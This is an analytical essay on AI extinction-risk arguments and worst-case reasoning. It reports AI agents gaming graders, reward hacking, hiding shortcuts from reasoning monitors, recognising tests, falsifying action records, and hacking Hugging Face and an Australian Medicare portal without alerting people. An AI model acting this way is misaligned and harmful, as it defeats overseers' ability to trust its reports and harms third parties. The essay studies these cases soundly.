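Claims that software is insecure are easy to make and hard to refute, so software companies often ask for a *proof of concept*, a working demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw, before they treat the flaw as serious. This saves engineers from chasing flaws that do no harm in practice, but it can mislead them if they find the lack of a demonstration reassuring. In April 2014 the internet company Cloudflare tried to steal a server's secret key through Heartbleed, a newly discovered flaw in widely used encryption software, and failed. It then invited the public to try, and outsiders succeeded within hours.

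Sceptics make a similar demand about AI, as Marcus does when he asks how a machine would actually kill everyone. Asking for a demonstration is reasonable when someone claims to have found a specific flaw. If a researcher says a particular hidden instruction makes an AI assistant leak its user's emails, they should be able to show it happening.

The demand is less reasonable as a reply to someone who doubts that a system is almost certainly safe, because the person who claims safety should provide the evidence. An inspector who reports that nobody has tested a suspension bridge's cables does not have to make the bridge collapse. But the inspector has shown only that the bridge's safety is unproven, not that it will fall. Similarly, doubts about AI companies' safeguards can discredit a risk estimate of one in a million without supporting an estimate of one in three.

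Some pessimists answer that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without predicting a single move. That is true, but the beginner's confidence comes from a long record of games between champions and beginners, and no such record exists for AI and humanity. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas people start out in control of the power stations and chip factories. It would be more useful to ask for demonstrations of individual steps toward extinction, such as a model deceiving its testers when it has something to gain, because researchers can test for many of these steps in a laboratory but cannot test for extinction itself.

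### Is the argument self-sealing?

Some critics of AI pessimism say that no evidence could ever count against it. If pessimists hold that superintelligence is unlike any past technology and that it could overcome any obstacle, they can dismiss every reassuring fact in advance, whether it concerns the history of technology or new safeguards.

After an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that worst-case thinking about superintelligence is dangerous because it distracts AI companies from mundane security failures. If superintelligence means an AI clever enough to bypass any security control, then by definition no control can hold it. Ordinary security can then do very little to prevent extinction, and everything depends on alignment. Korman quotes Nate Soares, the president of MIRI,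 who fears an AI that could start with almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons. He also quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who thinks that in the long run people can only make such systems not want to do harm.

Korman has a point, because defining such an AI does not show that it will ever exist. If superintelligence instead means an AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking, we have to check whether each control would hold against it. Shannon's cipher would, for example, but the people guarding the key might give it up. The conclusion that security is pointless also repeats a mistake that Herley finds in the traditional threat model, which is to treat any imperfect defence as worthless. By that standard, almost no single precaution has any value. But a control that would fail against a superintelligence may still stop a weaker AI, or give people time to notice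 that something is wrong.

Many people who worry about AI don't rely on this definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. This makes it possible to test the charge by asking what would count against each premise:

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans | Progress stalls for decades below the human level |
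| People have strong incentives to build them | Tools that only answer questions prove more profitable |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | Developers can reliably predict how a new model will act in situations they never tested |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people | Models with deliberately planted bad aims pass up chances to gain power |
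| This grows until humanity loses all control | People keep containing incidents as easily as before, even as models improve |
| Losing control would be an existential catastrophe | Probably no observation, since this depends mostly on what people value |

Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The argument is therefore open to revision, though a sceptic could fairly ask what would have lowered the figure. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, also treats the matter as open.

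It is harder to answer the charge when a pessimist says that a dangerous AI would behave well during testing. Suppose that someone gives a 20% probability to a model being misaligned. A misaligned model would fail a certain safety test only 30% of the time, because it usually hides its aims, and a safe model would fail it 2% of the time. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the model is misaligned becomes:

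- **If it fails:** (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 79%.
- **If it passes:** (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 15%.

The pessimist is right to give the pass much less weight than the failure. But if a failure raises the estimate, a pass must lower it at least a little. The charge is justified against anyone who would raise the estimate after either result.

Sceptics can also make their argument impossible to disprove. Someone who attributes every AI incident to ordinary software bugs should be able to describe an incident that such bugs would not explain.

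### Vivid dangers and opposite dangers

A frightening outcome can distract people from how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls *probability neglect*. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a $20 penalty or of a painful electric shock. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median payments were $7 and $10, so a chance 99 times as large raised the median payment by less than half.

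Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the average rose from $133 to $241, a smaller percentage increase. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so this is weaker evidence than the shock experiment.

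People can also treat a small risk as zero. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to a 1% chance.

The biological weapons scene in *AI 2027* is the kind of vivid picture that leads to probability neglect. Readers who imagine it may be about as frightened by a 1% risk as by a 20% risk. The strength of their fear is therefore a poor guide to the probability, but this is no reason to think the probability is low.

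Sunstein allows an exception for people who cannot assign any probabilities, who might do well to focus on the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can estimate the risk from AI might therefore support the worst-case reasoning that they want governments to avoid. However, in a later paper, *Knightian Uncertainty*, Sunstein warns of serious problems if eliminating the worst case would create high risks and costs or sacrifice large benefits.

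Precautions have worst cases of their own. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, examines the rule that governments should restrict an activity until somebody proves it safe. He argues that the strong form of the rule leads "in no direction at all", because restrictions also create risks, which the rule forbids too. A short version of the argument, the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, uses the example of arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case, a loose limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year. But a stricter limit could also do harm if it made piped water so expensive that some people turned to contaminated wells.

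Both building superhuman AI and stopping it could lead to disaster. If companies build it, it may kill everyone. If one government stops its own companies, people may die of diseases that AI would have cured, or a less careful country may build it first. If all governments agree to stop, the powers they need to enforce the agreement could help a dictatorship become permanent.

Sunstein accepts that it can be sensible to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of disaster. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can lift a mistaken ban, although too late for those who died waiting for a cure. This difference favours caution if delay is the worst that a ban can cause. But if a ban could lead to a permanent dictatorship, that would be irreversible too, and might itself count as an existential catastrophe. To choose between two irreversible dangers, people need some idea of how likely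 each one is, and worst-case reasoning does not supply it.

### A design rule or a forecast?

An engineer may design a bridge to survive a storm that has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. If the bridge stands for 100 years, the chance that such a storm ever hits it is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. The stronger bridge may still be worth its price, given the harm a collapse would do. Worst-case reasoning serves here as a design rule, not a prediction, so the engineer has made no mistake if the storm never comes.

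*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, which he thinks people often confuse. Mary Phuong suggested sorting them into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do.

Cryptographers assume a bad case, in which an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know this is usually false. A method that works under this assumption also works under easier conditions, and if they find no such method, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out some other way. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to analyze than a realistic one.

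Researchers may also concentrate on bad cases because their work can do the most good there. Shlegeris models humanity's chance of success as an S-shaped logistic curve that rises with progress in alignment research and falls with the difficulty of the problem. The gain from a little more progress is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good in the first case. Someone who puts the overall risk at 5% should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, while someone who puts it at 95% should work on scenarios that are better, so the scenarios researchers study don't show what they expect to happen.

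Shlegeris expects the worst case when an AI is already misaligned and is looking for ways around its overseers. If ten clever people check its proposals for hidden dangers, he expects it to find one that they miss. Blocking some of its strategies achieves little if others remain. But he does not regard the training procedure as an enemy, because it is not trying to produce a dangerous model. If half of the models that training might produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half. The risk from training therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, not merely on whether any exist. Shlegeris himself confused the two situations until the day before he wrote the post.

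Many unlikely dangers can also add up to a gloomy forecast. Shlegeris thinks it unlikely that a terrorist will get a job labeling an AI's training data and sabotage the data, but he suspects that there are about a hundred dangers as plausible as that one. If each had a 0.5% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%.

Several of the criticisms do not apply to design rules. A company can prepare for a model that hides its aims without proving that such a model exists or predicting when one will appear. But it still has to consider the downsides of its precautions. Schneier's complaint about neglected benefits, Herley's about precautions that pile up and Sunstein's about opposite dangers all apply to design rules as much as to forecasts. A bridge designed to survive any conceivable storm might be so expensive that the town never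 builds it and keeps using an unsafe ferry.

The objections about evidence apply when someone treats a rule about what to prepare for as a forecast of what will happen. Advice to prepare for an AI that hides its aims does not imply that AI will probably hide its aims, and anyone who predicts that it will should say what would count against the prediction. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they argue that nobody should prepare for a scenario because it is unlikely. Moving from the rule to the forecast is sound only when there are independent grounds for thinking failure likely, such as a capable adversary already looking for a way to cause it.

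## Does AI development face an adversary?

AI companies have human adversaries who try to make models do things their developers forbid. It is less clear whether anything within AI development itself searches for weak points. One candidate is training, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Another is a misaligned AI that looks for ways around its makers' precautions. If neither is an adversary, a good safety record is much stronger evidence of safety, because failures inside the company will occur only by chance.

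### Three possible adversaries

People who misuse a model study its defences and change their methods when something stops them, which is why so many published defences against jailbreaks have failed. Few people doubt that worst-case reasoning suits this threat.

Training is harder to classify. A developer gives a model tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This process has no aims and no knowledge of its designers. But if exploiting a gap in the scoring rule scores better than doing the task as intended, training will reinforce the exploit, just as repeated spraying with herbicide selects for weeds that survive it.

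A misaligned AI could plan to get around its developers. It would also already have inside access, because it would run on the company's own computers and might write much of the company's code. An outside attacker would have to break in to reach the same position.

### Pope's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope wrote a long reply to a podcast in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. Among other objections, he rejected the idea that experience of computer security is a good guide to alignment. His reasoning has four steps:

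1. Computer security is hard because attackers adapt. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none.
2. Training does not adapt to defeat its designers. If a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, using it once does not make it less reliable the next time.
3. A training method that works 99% of the time is therefore close to a full solution, although a defence with the same figure would be poor security.
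4. Machine learning also tolerates changes that would ruin a secure system, which is another sign that intuitions from security do not carry over.

As examples of this tolerance, Pope says researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, join parts of two separately trained models, or double a model's size without redesigning it. By contrast, swapping two steps of an encryption method usually produces nonsense or a security hole, and doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks may cause an explosion.

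Pope's examples show that machine learning tolerates changes that nobody chose for their harmful effects. Image-recognition models also cope well with a little random noise, yet a tiny, carefully chosen alteration made a model classify Carlini's picture of a tabby cat as guacamole. Pope's examples cannot show that nothing in AI development is looking for such weaknesses.

The argument about 99% is stronger, but the figure can mean two things. Pope means that 99 out of 100 uses of the method produce an AI with good values. Fifty independent uses would then have about a 40% chance of producing at least one AI without good values, though the risk from each use would stay at 1%. The figure could also mean that a model behaves well in 99% of situations. Training doesn't make the other 1% more common once the model is in use, but users may seek out those situations, and so may the model if they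 help it complete a task.

Pope answers that no AI has to behave well in every conceivable situation. Extreme pain or hunger could make anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He thinks it matters more whether a person or an AI moves towards or away from such situations. He gave GPT-4 a scenario in which it could avoid manipulation by turning off its cameras. When GPT-4 accepted that it could control the cameras, it turned them off about half the time. This informal trial of an old model is weak evidence, but the criterion is useful because researchers can test newer models against it.

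### Training as a search

A commenter replied that computer security differs from other software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that the point of AI is to build something that thinks. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back, though he agreed that a misaligned AI would and that the security mindset would be appropriate once one existed.

The commenter accepted that training is neutral but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the developer's examples. Whether the resulting program is an adversary depends mostly on the examples and the scoring rule. The commenter thinks most choices of these would lead to a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when making them, before any adversary exists. Pope is more optimistic because large models pretrained on huge amounts of text are much better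 at inferring from a few examples what a developer wants.

By the end of this exchange, the two agree about what training is but disagree about how often it goes wrong. Shlegeris similarly argued that the risk from training depends on how common dangerous models are. A reference class of trained models could help settle how common they are, but the AI that people fear most would be more capable than any model in the class.

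Pope advises developers not to reward AI systems for bad actions. His example is ice cream, which people seek out again because they found eating it rewarding. Someone who never tasted it would not acquire the habit. He admits that the advice is hard to follow, since developers often use scoring rules whose exact effects they don't know. On this point his view is closest to the commenter's, because a search will find gaps in a scoring rule that developers overlooked.

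### The aim of not creating an adversary

Pope and the people he criticizes both want AI that never tries to defeat its makers. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, recommends never facing a superhuman adversary and treats physical barriers around an AI as a backup at best. It also suggests imagining that an AI suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If the AI would then do harm, its design is already faulty, even if the AI is too weak to do harm today.

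Arbital nevertheless advises developers to think like security engineers, because an AI will search for unexpected ways to get more of whatever its design rewards. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a theoretical AI that takes whatever actions maximize its reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal and use it to train AIXI. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get an even higher reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI would then be working against its creators while functioning exactly as designed.

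Soares applies the point about search to AI itself. A capable *optimiser*, a system that searches for the best way to achieve some goal, can bring about the strange circumstances in which a rare flaw matters. A goal is also often best satisfied in extreme cases. If Soares is right, every deployment of a sufficiently capable optimiser is a worst case, because the system will search for situations its designers didn't anticipate.

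The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a partial answer in an earlier online discussion. He expects useful AI to understand common sense and to be unsure exactly what people want. Since most strange and extreme outcomes are good for only a few goals, an AI unsure of its goal has a reason to avoid them. He also hopes that smaller failures will reveal the overlooked situations in time. However, he agrees that an accident in training could create an adversary, which would make the accident hard to correct. In his view, developers need a very low accident rate, but they don't face an adversary until an accident has happened.

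### Models that exploit their scoring

By 2025, researchers had good evidence that models find gaps in their scoring. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025) reports how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated on two collections of programming and research tasks. The study was done at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. o3 cheated in 0.7% of 1,087 attempts in one collection and in 30% of 128 attempts in the other, where it could read the scoring program. The tasks differed in other ways too, but it is easier to find a gap in a rule that one can read. In one task that called for a faster program, o3 found and submitted the answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

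METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar problem with GPT-5. An AI system that reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating, but the review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose to hide its abilities.

People who search for such behaviour can find varied examples. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that offered awards for clear, reproducible cases of AI *agents* (systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The contest received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. Contestants were looking for failures and submitted only the ones they found, so neither number is a base rate.

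Punishing a model for taking shortcuts may only teach it not to mention them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have seen a large improvement.

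The penalty discouraged writing about shortcuts, so training favoured reasoning that left them out. This could happen without the model setting out to deceive anyone. As Pope says, such a process does not plot, but it does search, as the commenter says. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. In separate tests, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when given the opportunity, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

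Worst-case reasoning suits some parts of training better than others. Training favours behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the scoring rule or in any monitor whose output affects the score. Developers should therefore ask what the worst behaviour is that could still score well. If a monitor's output never affects training, training doesn't select for behaviour that fools it. But developers can still select for such behaviour if they train many models and keep the one the monitor rates highest.

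### Models that recognize tests

Good test results are less reassuring if a model can tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify the tests. Given one example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the people in the study scored 92%.

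A model that cannot recognize tests cannot save its bad behaviour for when it is not being tested. By 2025, developers could no longer count on models being unable to recognize tests, though a model that recognizes one may still behave as it would elsewhere.

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents knew which test they were taking and had read the research paper that describes it. Their beliefs about the grading led them to break into another company.

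### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

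From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires, so many agents had an impossible task. Some discovered they could leave messages for other agents, and about 1,200 eventually used the main message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it.

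The agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read that a grader would check how they reached each answer, and they did not know that OpenAI had left this check out. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a grader that did not exist, and some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain false records, but all the false records that the investigators found were small and obvious trials.

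This effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the grader. On July 11 they got into the company's internal systems, and they then read private database records and code. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been using the message board for at least four hours.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined. An agent could have several reasons:

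| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
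| Helping other agents | 21 |

The grader was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorized access only to the target server. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher and ask for private data. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted one.

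The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about deceiving people. They also wrote frankly about their cheating, apparently assuming that the grader would not read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been frank because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. If so, that practice helps keep the transcripts informative, which is also why Google doesn't penalize its models' written reasoning.

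The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions in advance, and it could remove confidential information from the published report. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not run themselves. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, which the investigators also used to read most of the transcripts. They worry that relying on Sol's reading made the agents look better behaved, or more impressive, than they were. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum post of the report, one reader objects to the narrow scope, and another argues against calling the report independent.

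### The Medicare portal

On June 18, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files. The government has since taken the portal offline and has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal health records.

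Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that officials said the agent was working on a health research task. The simplest explanation is that it was looking for data to complete the task. OpenAI informed the government on September 10, 84 days after the event, by writing to Medicare's public email address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays in Canberra as well.

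Agents can also overstep in much more ordinary settings. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity agency, commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change (ASD, 2026). The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step.

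### Two readings of the incidents

One reading is that capable agents already search for openings that nobody planned for. OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face, because its agents had been finding unauthorized ways to communicate since May. In early July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, dealt with the weakness it had found and wiped the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day a new set of agents had found another way to communicate. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw. This is much closer to Pope's description of computer security, where a defence soon stops working, than to his description of training.

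One reader of the forum post wrote that people had predicted this kind of behaviour long ago, though in less detail. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one we get.

The other reading is that these were ordinary security failures, which people caught and repaired. The agents used working login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. They also passed through a rented computing service, whose chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, in which the agents were told to hack and many had no honest way to succeed. Another reader of the forum post wants researchers to stop using ExploitGym for that reason. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, the computer scientist Albert Zomaya says the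 agent developed no motive of its own and pursued its assigned task too far. Korman likewise sees the Medicare incident as a mundane security failure.

"Caught and repaired" is partly true. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, and Scientific American reports that the company's own AI was integral to detecting the attack. But OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Luck may also have helped, since many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12 for reasons the investigators could not determine. After July 13, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

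The two readings are compatible, because an agent that searches for flaws can get in through an ordinary failure. But ordinary failures don't explain why the agents were searching, or why hundreds of them shared what they found and carried on after writing that the attack was outside their task. The second premise of the argument from search, that something capable will search for flaws, is therefore true of some AI agents today, at least when they have a task they cannot complete honestly.

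The agents' motives give less support to predictions of extinction. The agents wanted a passing grade and mostly left human beings out of their reasoning. Still, 66 of the 100 agents wanted computing resources or login details as a means to that grade. Pessimists have long argued that an AI with a trivial final goal could still seek power as a means to it. Someone who has been counting uneventful years as evidence of safety should now count these incidents as evidence against it, but as small, visible accidents rather than attempts to take over.

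Pope's figure of 99% also has different implications when a company runs many copies of one model, because the copies are far more likely to all misbehave than the same number of independent systems. The agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and the others may never have found it. But one agent's discovery soon reached hundreds of others, nearly all copies of the same model, and they responded in much the same way.

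The two readings lead to different predictions. If the incidents were mainly ordinary failures, better isolation and fairer tests should make them rarer even as models improve. If capable agents look for openings wherever they work, closing the known ones will mostly move the incidents elsewhere, and their number will fall only when developers change what the agents are trying to achieve.

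## How have past alarms and past reassurances turned out?

People have predicted many catastrophes that never came, and sceptics about AI risk often cite them. Pessimists can answer with cases in which experts called something impossible or safe shortly before being proved wrong. Examples of both errors are easy to find, but their frequency is much harder to estimate because people who collect failed predictions usually look for only one kind.

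### Predictions of war and famine

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* that the fear of AI is the latest in a century of similar fears. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilization. After the Second World War, the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and unavoidable. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war", fought with nuclear weapons. But the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller says alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI.

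Morgenthau's prediction is the clearest failure on the list because he allowed for no other outcome. The 47 years since then without a nuclear war refute his certainty, but they don't show that every fear of nuclear war was unfounded. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1979 to 2026 would have been 62%. The prediction from between the world wars is harder to score. The next war did come and killed tens of millions of people, but armies hardly used the poison gas that had caused the alarm, and European civilization survived.

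Famine is the other standard example. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich as predicting in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. That would have been at least a billion deaths in a world of 3.7 billion people. Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, and the world's population has more than doubled since. Ehrlich can't say that his warning averted the disaster, because he had written in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions would starve whatever emergency programmes governments began.

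In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine. CSIS argues that every earlier panic of this kind was mistaken and that the fear of AI is no different. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists similar alarms, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

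Some of the predictions on these lists did not fail in the way their critics suggest. Issues & Insights includes a 2018 warning, passed on by the climate activist Greta Thunberg, that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. Five years was the deadline for ending fossil fuel use, so the warning may be badly exaggerated, but humanity's survival past that deadline doesn't refute it. The editorial also mocks President Jimmy Carter for warning in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. Carter was describing what would happen if demand kept growing by 5% a year, and it didn't. Proven reserves also grow when companies find more oil.

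### Early fears about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell typed the false statement that vaccines cause autism into a smaller version, and it continued fluently with equally false claims about brain damage and infant deaths. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller ones, and no flood of propaganda from GPT-2 followed.

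Sceptics can fairly count OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm, because the company was wrong about how much harm the model would do. But OpenAI had described a possible danger without giving a probability or a date, and people have since used far better models for the purposes it listed.

Yudkowsky has made bolder predictions. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, collects several that failed or now look unlikely:

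- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing an AI that could improve itself. He suggested that the world's economic output might then grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week.

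AI has instead advanced through enormous amounts of data and computing power, which Garfinkel thinks fits Hanson's side of the debate better.

Garfinkel admits that he chose the examples because they were bad and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has also disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel still finds the early predictions informative, because they resemble Yudkowsky's current view that a new technology, AI, will almost certainly kill everyone soon. He concludes only that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but not defer to his estimates more than to those of other clever people who have spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel also thinks that misaligned AI deserves extremely serious attention.

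In a reply to Yudkowsky, Pope adds two of Yudkowsky's technical misjudgements. Yudkowsky once ridiculed designers who expected neural networks to become intelligent because they resemble the brain, but all the leading language models are neural networks. He also assumed that generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by competing against a second network, could not have worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, got them working in less than a day.

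In the first error, Yudkowsky underestimated how well a method would work, so correcting for it means expecting powerful AI sooner. The second is better evidence for Pope's optimism, because Yudkowsky was using the supposed difficulty of these networks to argue that a complicated alignment plan would not work on the first try. Neither error refutes his arguments for danger, but both weaken the case for trusting his intuitions about what is hard.

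### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

In his November essay, Pinker pointed out that 2027 was only about six weeks away. He also noted that the forecasters had called 2027 the *modal*, or single most likely, year and that their *medians* were somewhat later. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can be well after the mode if many later years are possible.

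News articles in early 2026 mistakenly compared the old mode with a newer median, which made the forecasters' change of mind look larger than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, which published the original forecast, explains this error. It also gives the history of two of the forecasters' medians, Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's, for when an AI will match the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

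| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the shift of about a year and a half behind the last row mainly to AI's faster progress in programming. The three forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

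The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI matching top experts at nearly everything will arrive before 2028.

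In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report is about the automation of AI research and provides no evidence about the next step, from AI that is superhuman at research to AI that is superhuman at everything. Data from other fields may arrive too slowly for that step to be quick. He also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments.

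Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their scenario's early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that, by February 2026, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their prediction.

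*AI 2027* was somewhat too fast about 2025, and its authors' later model was too slow about 2026. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they inferred from METR's report in November. Quoted alone, the January dates could make them look as if they keep postponing the catastrophe they predict, while the November dates could make them look vindicated. Neither set of dates settles whether the alarm is right, because extinction in the scenario comes in mid-2030 and depends on the AI's goals as well as on when it arrives.

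### Experts who said it would not happen

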